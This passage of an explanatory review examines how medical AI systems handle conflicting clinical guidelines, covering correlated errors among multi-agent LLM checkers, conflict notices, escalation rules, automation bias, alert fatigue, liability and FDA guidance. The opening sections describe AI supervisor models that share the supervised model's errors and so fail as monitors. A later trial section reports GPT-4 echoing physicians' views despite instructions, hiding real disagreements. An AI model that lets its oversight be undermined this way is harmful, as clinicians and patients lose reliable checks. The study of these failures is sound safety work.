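Both supervisors are equally accurate, but an answer approved by the second is more than five times as likely to be wrong. The second also agrees with the model more often, on 92% of questions instead of 82%, so a hospital that judged supervisors by how often they agree with the model would choose the worse one.

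The MedGuards counts allow the same calculation for a real medical task. The two Doubao agents were wrong on an average of about 23% of the 925 notes. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on at most 49 notes, but both were wrong on 160, and those cases never reached the arbiter. The two GPT-4o-mini agents were both wrong on 223 notes, about twice the maximum of 113 under independence.

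Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found the same weakness in MA-RAG, which searches only when its answers differ. They ran the system unchanged with Qwen3-8B on US licensing exam questions. All eight first-round answers agreed on 746 questions (59%), so MA-RAG retrieved nothing for them, and 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

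One proposed remedy is to search for evidence against a unanimous answer, then have the model answer eight more times with that evidence provided. Across the tests, this overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. At the higher rates, it would overturn about 27 of the 100 wrong answers on the licensing exam, but also 36 of the 646 right ones. It is therefore better to treat a reversal as a warning that the original answer may be wrong than to accept the new answer as a correction.

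Wang, Wang and Yang use it that way, together with a check on whether the eight explanations support one another, since a model that repeats an error may justify it differently each time. With both signals, their system answered 55% of the questions on which all eight answers agreed and declined the rest. Of the answers it gave, 9.0% were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all the unanimous answers.

Agents that run on the same model are the most likely to share errors, and using models from different companies may reduce this overlap but does not remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 general-knowledge questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more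 similar errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key, since two good models that both give the right answer will then be recorded as sharing an error. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model would miss another's mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured a similar effect directly by using one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model generally overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared wrong answers as correct.

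No comparable study covers a large set of medical questions and models from many companies. The nearest recent evidence comes from law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right on only 75% of questions would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting often failed to select the correct answer.

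### Disputes without a single right answer

The accuracy figures for MA-RAG and SEMA-RAG come from questions with one accepted answer. A real dispute between guidelines may have no such answer, and even an exam's answer can go out of date. The answer key for the question about the man with HIV lists the pneumococcal vaccine as right and the shingles vaccine as wrong. In 2021, US vaccine advisers recommended a newer shingles vaccine, which contains no live virus, for adults with weakened immune systems, so a doctor could now defend choosing the shingles vaccine.

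MA-RAG treats disagreement as a gap in the model's knowledge and keeps searching until its answers converge or the rounds run out. For probiotics in gastroenteritis, the outcome could depend on whether the search found more passages from the American society or the European one. A final vote of five to three would produce the same output as a unanimous one. SEMA-RAG's report has a section for conflicting evidence, which a clinician could find useful, but the last instruction given to the system is to choose exactly one option.

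MedGuards gives limited evidence on adding a second agent when several answers are acceptable. When Ma and colleagues had a second agent revise the corrected sentence, the word-overlap score against the reference correction fell from 0.537 to 0.367. They suggest that agents can write different valid corrections that are hard to reconcile. Because word overlap does not measure medical accuracy, the test cannot show whether the second agent made the notes less accurate.

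## Telling the user about a conflict and passing the decision to a clinician

A rule or a second model cannot safely resolve every conflict. When neither can, the system can tell the user about the disagreement, pass the decision to a clinician, or do both. These options work only if someone reads the message and judges it well, and studies of AI advice and clinical alerts show that people often do not.

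### What a useful notice contains

A useful conflict notice gives the positions, their sources and dates, the reason they differ, what the disagreement means for this patient, and what would settle it. The two notices below illustrate this for the probiotics dispute. The patient is a three-year-old in Ohio with acute gastroenteritis, and the record doesn't list the child's current medicines. This version is for the clinician:

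> Guidelines disagree on probiotics for acute gastroenteritis. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA, 2020) suggests against them, while the European paediatric society ESPGHAN (2023) suggests any one of four named treatments, including *L. rhamnosus* GG. Both recommendations are conditional. They differ because the AGA gave extra weight to North American data, including two large trials that found no benefit, whereas ESPGHAN judged each strain separately. The AGA's reasoning applies most directly to a child in the US. Probiotics might shorten the diarrhoea by about a day (low certainty). The decision depends first on whether the child has an immune disorder or takes medicines that suppress immunity, since live microbes could then be dangerous. If neither applies, it depends on whether the parents want to pay for an uncertain benefit. Another literature search is unlikely to help.

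And this one is for the parent:

> Medical groups disagree about probiotics for a stomach bug like your child's. In 2020 an American group advised against them, partly because two large studies in the US and Canada found no benefit. In 2023 a European group said certain products may be worth trying. They might shorten the diarrhoea by about a day, but this is uncertain, and it is reasonable to skip them. Giving enough fluids matters more. If your child has a weak immune system or takes medicine that affects it, they should not have probiotics until you have spoken to a doctor. Your child needs medical help now if they are very drowsy, are hardly passing urine or have blood in their stool.

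The parent's notice leaves out the strain and the grading terms but keeps both positions and the uncertainty. Both notices make clear that the recommendations are weak. ARCagent, the ME/CFS system, also has separate modes for patients and clinicians.

The information needed to settle a conflict depends on its cause. It may be the country where the patient receives care, or whether low blood pressure recovers after a change of medicine. If a guideline has been superseded, one line telling the user that the advice has changed is enough.

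### The CURE-AI rule for disagreeing with a protocol

A system also needs a rule for when to involve a clinician. In *CURE-AI*, Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026) propose five rules that turn a model's uncertainty into an action, such as requesting a missing blood test. One of them passes a decision to a person when the model's total uncertainty, multiplied by the seriousness of the decision, exceeds a safety threshold. For example, with an invented threshold of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, a decision with a seriousness of 9 would go to a person (0.2 × 9 = 1.8), but one with a seriousness of 2 would not (0.2 × 2 = 0.4). This rule does not protect against a model that is confidently wrong, because its uncertainty is low.

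Another rule covers conflicts between the model and a hospital protocol. In simplified form, it is:

```
if a protocol is active and the model's proposal differs from it:
    if Risk(model's proposal) > threshold:
        escalate the conflict to a clinical supervisor
    else:
        suppress the model's proposal
```

The paper's explanation of this rule does not match its formula. In the explanation, the system flags a conflict when following the protocol might put the patient at risk. The formula instead tests P_AI, a symbol the paper never defines. Since the last line suppresses P_AI, it must stand for the model's own proposal. The two versions give opposite results in half of the possible cases:

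| Following the protocol | Following the model | Explanation | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Safe | Flag | Suppress |
| Safe | Risky | No flag | Escalate |
| Risky | Risky | Flag | Escalate |
| Safe | Safe | No flag | Suppress |

The case in the top row is the most dangerous. Suppose a protocol sets a standard insulin dose, but the patient's kidneys are failing and the model proposes less. Insulin lasts longer when the kidneys fail, so the standard dose could cause dangerously low blood sugar. According to the explanation, the system should issue an alert, but under the formula the smaller dose counts as low-risk, so the system hides it and the patient gets the standard dose.

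The paper's own example reverses the roles. The model calculates a standard dose for a 65-year-old whose kidney function has dropped, but the hospital's kidney protocol requires an adjusted one. The system warns the clinician and proposes the protocol's dose, a response that matches neither of the formula's two outcomes. The paper's tables also differ. In one, protocols override uncertain AI recommendations, while in the other, the system shows the mismatch to a clinician.

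A better rule would escalate to a clinician when the protocol looks substantially more dangerous than the alternative. But the model that proposed the alternative would probably also estimate the risks, so a mistake about the patient could distort both its proposal and the decision to escalate.

Suppression also hides small disagreements that matter when added up across many patients. If a protocol still sets the threshold for blood pressure drugs at 140 after the national guideline has moved to 130, the risk to any one patient over the next few months is small, so the system would suppress the newer advice every time and nobody would learn that the protocol was out of date. A hospital could avoid this by logging suppressed proposals and reviewing them in batches.

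CURE-AI is a blueprint that Zikos and colleagues have not tested with clinicians or patient records. They would let each hospital set its own thresholds and make its governance board responsible for keeping the rules current. One of their proposed tests is whether the system reduces protocol violations, but this would count a clinician's correct decision to give the smaller insulin dose as a violation.

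### Advice from patients' own AI tools

Patients also arrive with advice from AI tools that the hospital doesn't control. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, suggest sorting this advice into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and health promotion | Sleep or fitness advice | Discusses it in the ordinary way, with no separate record |
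| Disease management, medicines, diagnosis and monitoring | Advice to take more insulin | Has a clinician review it, with same-day review or a specialist if it could change treatment |
| Safety-critical | Suicidal thoughts, heart symptoms, a severe drug interaction | Escalates immediately through existing emergency routes |

For the upper two tiers, the clinician records what the AI advised, why they accepted, changed or rejected it, any patient preference that affected the decision, and the final plan. The patient supplies a screenshot showing the tool's name, the date and the period its data cover. If nobody can trace the AI's claim to a source, the clinician treats it as something the patient reported, not as independent evidence.

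In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI tool reads a diabetic patient's glucose monitor and suggests more long-acting insulin, but the specialist advises against it because of recent episodes of low blood sugar missing from the monitor's data. A notice that said only "AI and doctor disagree" would not tell the user that the AI lacked this information.

CURE-AI sorts conflicts by calculated risk, whereas these tiers start from the subject of the advice. Reception staff can judge the subject more easily, but it can mislead. "Walk five minutes longer every week" looks like lifestyle advice, yet for someone with ME/CFS it resembles the fixed exercise increases that NICE tells clinicians not to offer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the same kind of advice can carry different risks for different patients, so a clinic could check the patient's diagnoses before assigning the lowest tier. One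 clear advantage of the tiers over CURE-AI's rule is that a minor disagreement becomes part of a conversation instead of disappearing. Both proposals are untested.

### How clinicians judge guideline-based advice

Passing a decision to a clinician assumes the clinician can add something the system lacks. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides a small test of this in intensive care. The patients were at risk of needing a ventilator and could receive either high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, which supports breathing without a tube in the windpipe. A statistical model estimated which treatment was more likely to keep each patient off a ventilator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read the patient's notes, checked that choice against two guidelines and issued a final recommendation.

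Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 of the cases. The final recommendation matched the guidelines in 19 (95%), but the physicians' overall verdict agreed with only 13 (65%). They therefore rejected at least six recommendations that followed the guidelines.

Some of their reasons were facts about the patient. Right-sided heart failure, vomiting blood or an altered mental state can make noninvasive ventilation unsafe, and the model had not detected these dangers. The researchers had left most such checks to clinicians at the bedside, because a patient's alertness or active bleeding may not yet be in the record. In other cases, either treatment was acceptable. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer meetings, reports that specialists similarly overruled guideline-based advice because of other illnesses, earlier side effects or patients' wishes that the AI had not been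 given.

The 65% is a rough figure. With 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%, and the researchers chose varied cases that would challenge the model, including some where it disagreed with the statistical model. The physicians also differed, agreeing with 17, 14 and 15 of the recommendations, so for some patients the result of an escalation would depend on which physician was on duty.

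### When clinicians want help

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied what kinds of AI information clinicians find useful in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using different AI displays to make decisions on complex cases.

When a guideline already determined the decision, physicians wanted the AI only to confirm their choice. They saw more use for it in complex cases, such as deciding how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatments, but they doubted that it could account for everything that made those cases complex. They preferred data on similar patients to a recommendation alone. Several wanted to form their own impression of the patient before seeing the AI's description.

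Some physicians found it reassuring to learn that the options had similar predicted outcomes or that colleagues were divided, because they could choose one without searching for a single right answer. Telling physicians that guidelines disagree might have the same effect. Physicians also reconsidered their plans when they saw that few colleagues had chosen the same plan. A notice that counts guidelines ("four recommend, one opposes") could put similar pressure on them, even if the four all rely on the same trial.

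The sepsis study examined how physicians reasoned, not whether patients did better. The physicians knew they were in a study and had time to explain themselves, which is seldom true on a ward.

### Automation bias

A clinician who receives a conflict together with the AI's preferred answer may accept that answer without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

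| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a working product performs.

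Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases, and about 70% consulted the suggestions. Physicians offered suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free suggestions.

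A randomised trial in cardiology is more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model, though they often described the hallucinations as mild. The researchers concluded that cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught its hallucinations, and that model and cardiologist together made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed, and being asked to report them may have made the cardiologists more watchful than they would be in a normal clinic.

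### The closest trials to a conflict notice

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing clinicians' decisions with and without a notice about conflicting guidelines, but two randomised trials tested something similar.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning about possible AI errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The design partly resembles the earlier trial's, but here every physician faced the same errors and only the warning differed. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families.

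The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The traffic light also warns a physician that something may be wrong without showing what to check, whereas a conflict notice would name the sources and the missing fact. If all three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

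Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested something closer to a notice that sets out a disagreement. They gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment of a case, compared it with the physician's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and commented on both. One group could consult the AI from the start, while the other answered first with ordinary resources, then saw the AI's assessment and the comparison and could revise their answers.

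Average scores were 85% for physicians who saw the AI first and 82% for those who saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. The 75% score for ordinary resources comes from the second group's own answers before seeing the AI, so some of that group's improvement could come from looking at the case a second time. No group used the AI without the comparison feature, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of listing disagreements.

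In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's second opinion in 52 cases (36%) but fell in 12 (8%). The AI was also less independent than the researchers intended. They told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's view, but the physician's answers were already in its context. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. Real disagreements probably disappeared before anyone could see them. A system can prevent this by getting the model's assessment in a separate call that omits the clinician's opinion.

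The model didn't produce the comparison in 10% of the cases in which physicians answered first. A fixed template that ordinary software fills in would be more dependable than an instruction to the model.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive too many warnings start to dismiss them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* reports a randomised trial in 38 primary care clinics, where a pop-up alert recommended guideline-based diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians overrode or dismissed 83% of the 2,677 alerts, ignored 5% and acted on 11%, and patients' headaches did not improve.

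Poor targeting probably contributed. The researchers reviewed the records of 1,355 patients and found that 46% either had no confirmed primary headache disorder or were already seeing a neurologist for headaches. Conflict detectors could easily be as poorly targeted, since they produce more false alarms as the number of documents grows.

Clinicians who dismiss an alert may still intend to act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of them, but in 88% of those overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those would also be sensible responses to a conflict notice. Clinicians selected these reasons from a menu, and the study doesn't show whether they followed through.

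Showing clinicians fewer warnings may do no harm. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81% of surveyed physicians felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts, and 55% admitted dismissing some unread. Removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what physicians prescribed, which suggests that those alerts had little effect. The removal was not randomised, so other changes in the hospital could have masked an effect.

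Clinicians may not reply to a message sent outside the consultation. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, a system sent 2,136 emails to 151 oncologists about patients who seemed likely to need a new treatment soon. Oncologists answered the attached survey for only 12% of the emails. They could read and use an email without completing the survey, but a system that passes a decision to a clinician depends on a reply, so it needs a deadline, a second person to contact and a safe default in the meantime.

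Oncologists disagreed with the AI in 44 of the 254 responses received, and in 27 of those 44 the scans showed mixed, unclear or slow changes. Only one was a clear false alarm. Most disagreements therefore concerned uncertain cases, where escalation is most likely to be worth a specialist's time.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, lists several remedies for alert fatigue. Hospitals can rank alerts by severity, require a reason for overriding the most serious ones, or have software learn which alerts each prescriber ignores. The evidence for each comes from single hospitals. Learning from ignored alerts is risky for guideline conflicts, because a clinician who often dismisses warnings about one drug would stop seeing them. Ranking by severity suits conflicts better. The system would interrupt only when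 the choice could cause serious harm and the clinician is about to act, and would show other disagreements as a line within the answer.

### Who answers for the decision

A clinician who receives a conflict notice also becomes responsible for responding to it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) analyses this responsibility under English law. It covers systems that find patterns in medical data, such as scan readers, but excludes generative models, so applying its analysis to a chatbot requires some extrapolation.

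English courts ask whether a doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and whether that practice is logically defensible. Following a NICE guideline is usually strong evidence of reasonable care, and a doctor who departs from one needs to explain why. When responsible specialists disagree, a doctor may be able to defend either course. This test would probably protect a doctor who followed either society's advice on probiotics after checking the child's immune status.

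Berz argues that doctors are not obliged to follow an AI just because it is more accurate on average. A doctor would need to justify ignoring its advice only if the tool was lawful to use, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand the reasons for the particular recommendation. A doctor who follows an AI against clear clinical signs may be negligent. Citing the AI's recommendation or a general distrust of computers is not a sufficient defence.

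The outcome of such a case could depend on the records kept. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep, and the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Berz recommends recording both the AI's advice and how the clinician weighed it. If a system following CURE-AI's suppression rule calculated that a protocol was dangerous and hid the result, the clinician could hardly be blamed for not considering it, and attention would turn to the hospital that chose the rule.

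Berz considers resolving disagreements between a doctor and an AI through a second doctor's review, an algorithm that decides, a discussion with the patient, or a combination of these. An algorithm would be fast and consistent but could overlook the patient's circumstances, and a second doctor's review takes time and may be subjective. Patients should know about the disagreement where it helps them choose, but they cannot be expected to judge which expert source is right. In high-stakes care, Berz suggests automatic escalation to human review, particularly when the AI's output shows low confidence or high risk. Hospitals might also set up standing panels with members from medicine, data science, law and ethics.

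Xie and colleagues divide responsibility in a similar way for tools that patients choose themselves. The developer is responsible for the tool's design, the hospital for its procedures, and the clinician for reasonable checks on advice that comes up during care. If a chatbot tells a patient with kidney disease to take anti-inflammatory painkillers often, the clinician isn't responsible for the chatbot's reasoning. But once the patient mentions the advice, the clinician should check kidney function and current medicines, explain the danger and offer a safer alternative.

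### What US regulators expect clinicians to see

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance is not binding and addresses whether software counts as a device, not who is liable for a mistake.

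One condition for the exemption is that the software lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) states that the intent must not be for the professional to "rely primarily" on those recommendations for an individual patient. The software must also support health professionals, so a notice written for parents would not qualify.

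According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its label state in plain language the intended use, the patients it covers, the information it needs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to an article in the National Law Review, the software should also show relevant facts about the patient and what is known and unknown. A recognised disagreement between guidelines seems to belong with this information, although neither source mentions such conflicts.

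Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the 2026 guidance is also more explicit than the 2022 version in permitting software to give a single recommendation. A product could therefore recommend no probiotic for the three-year-old without listing the alternatives as equal options. But if it cited only the AGA, the clinician could check that source and still not learn that ESPGHAN disagrees.

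According to another National Law Review article, the FDA will consider how urgent a decision is and how much of it the software automates when judging whether a professional can really review the basis for its recommendation. A doctor has time to read a notice about probiotics but may have no time to compare sources when a patient has suspected meningitis, so software for the meningitis decision is more likely to count as a medical device.
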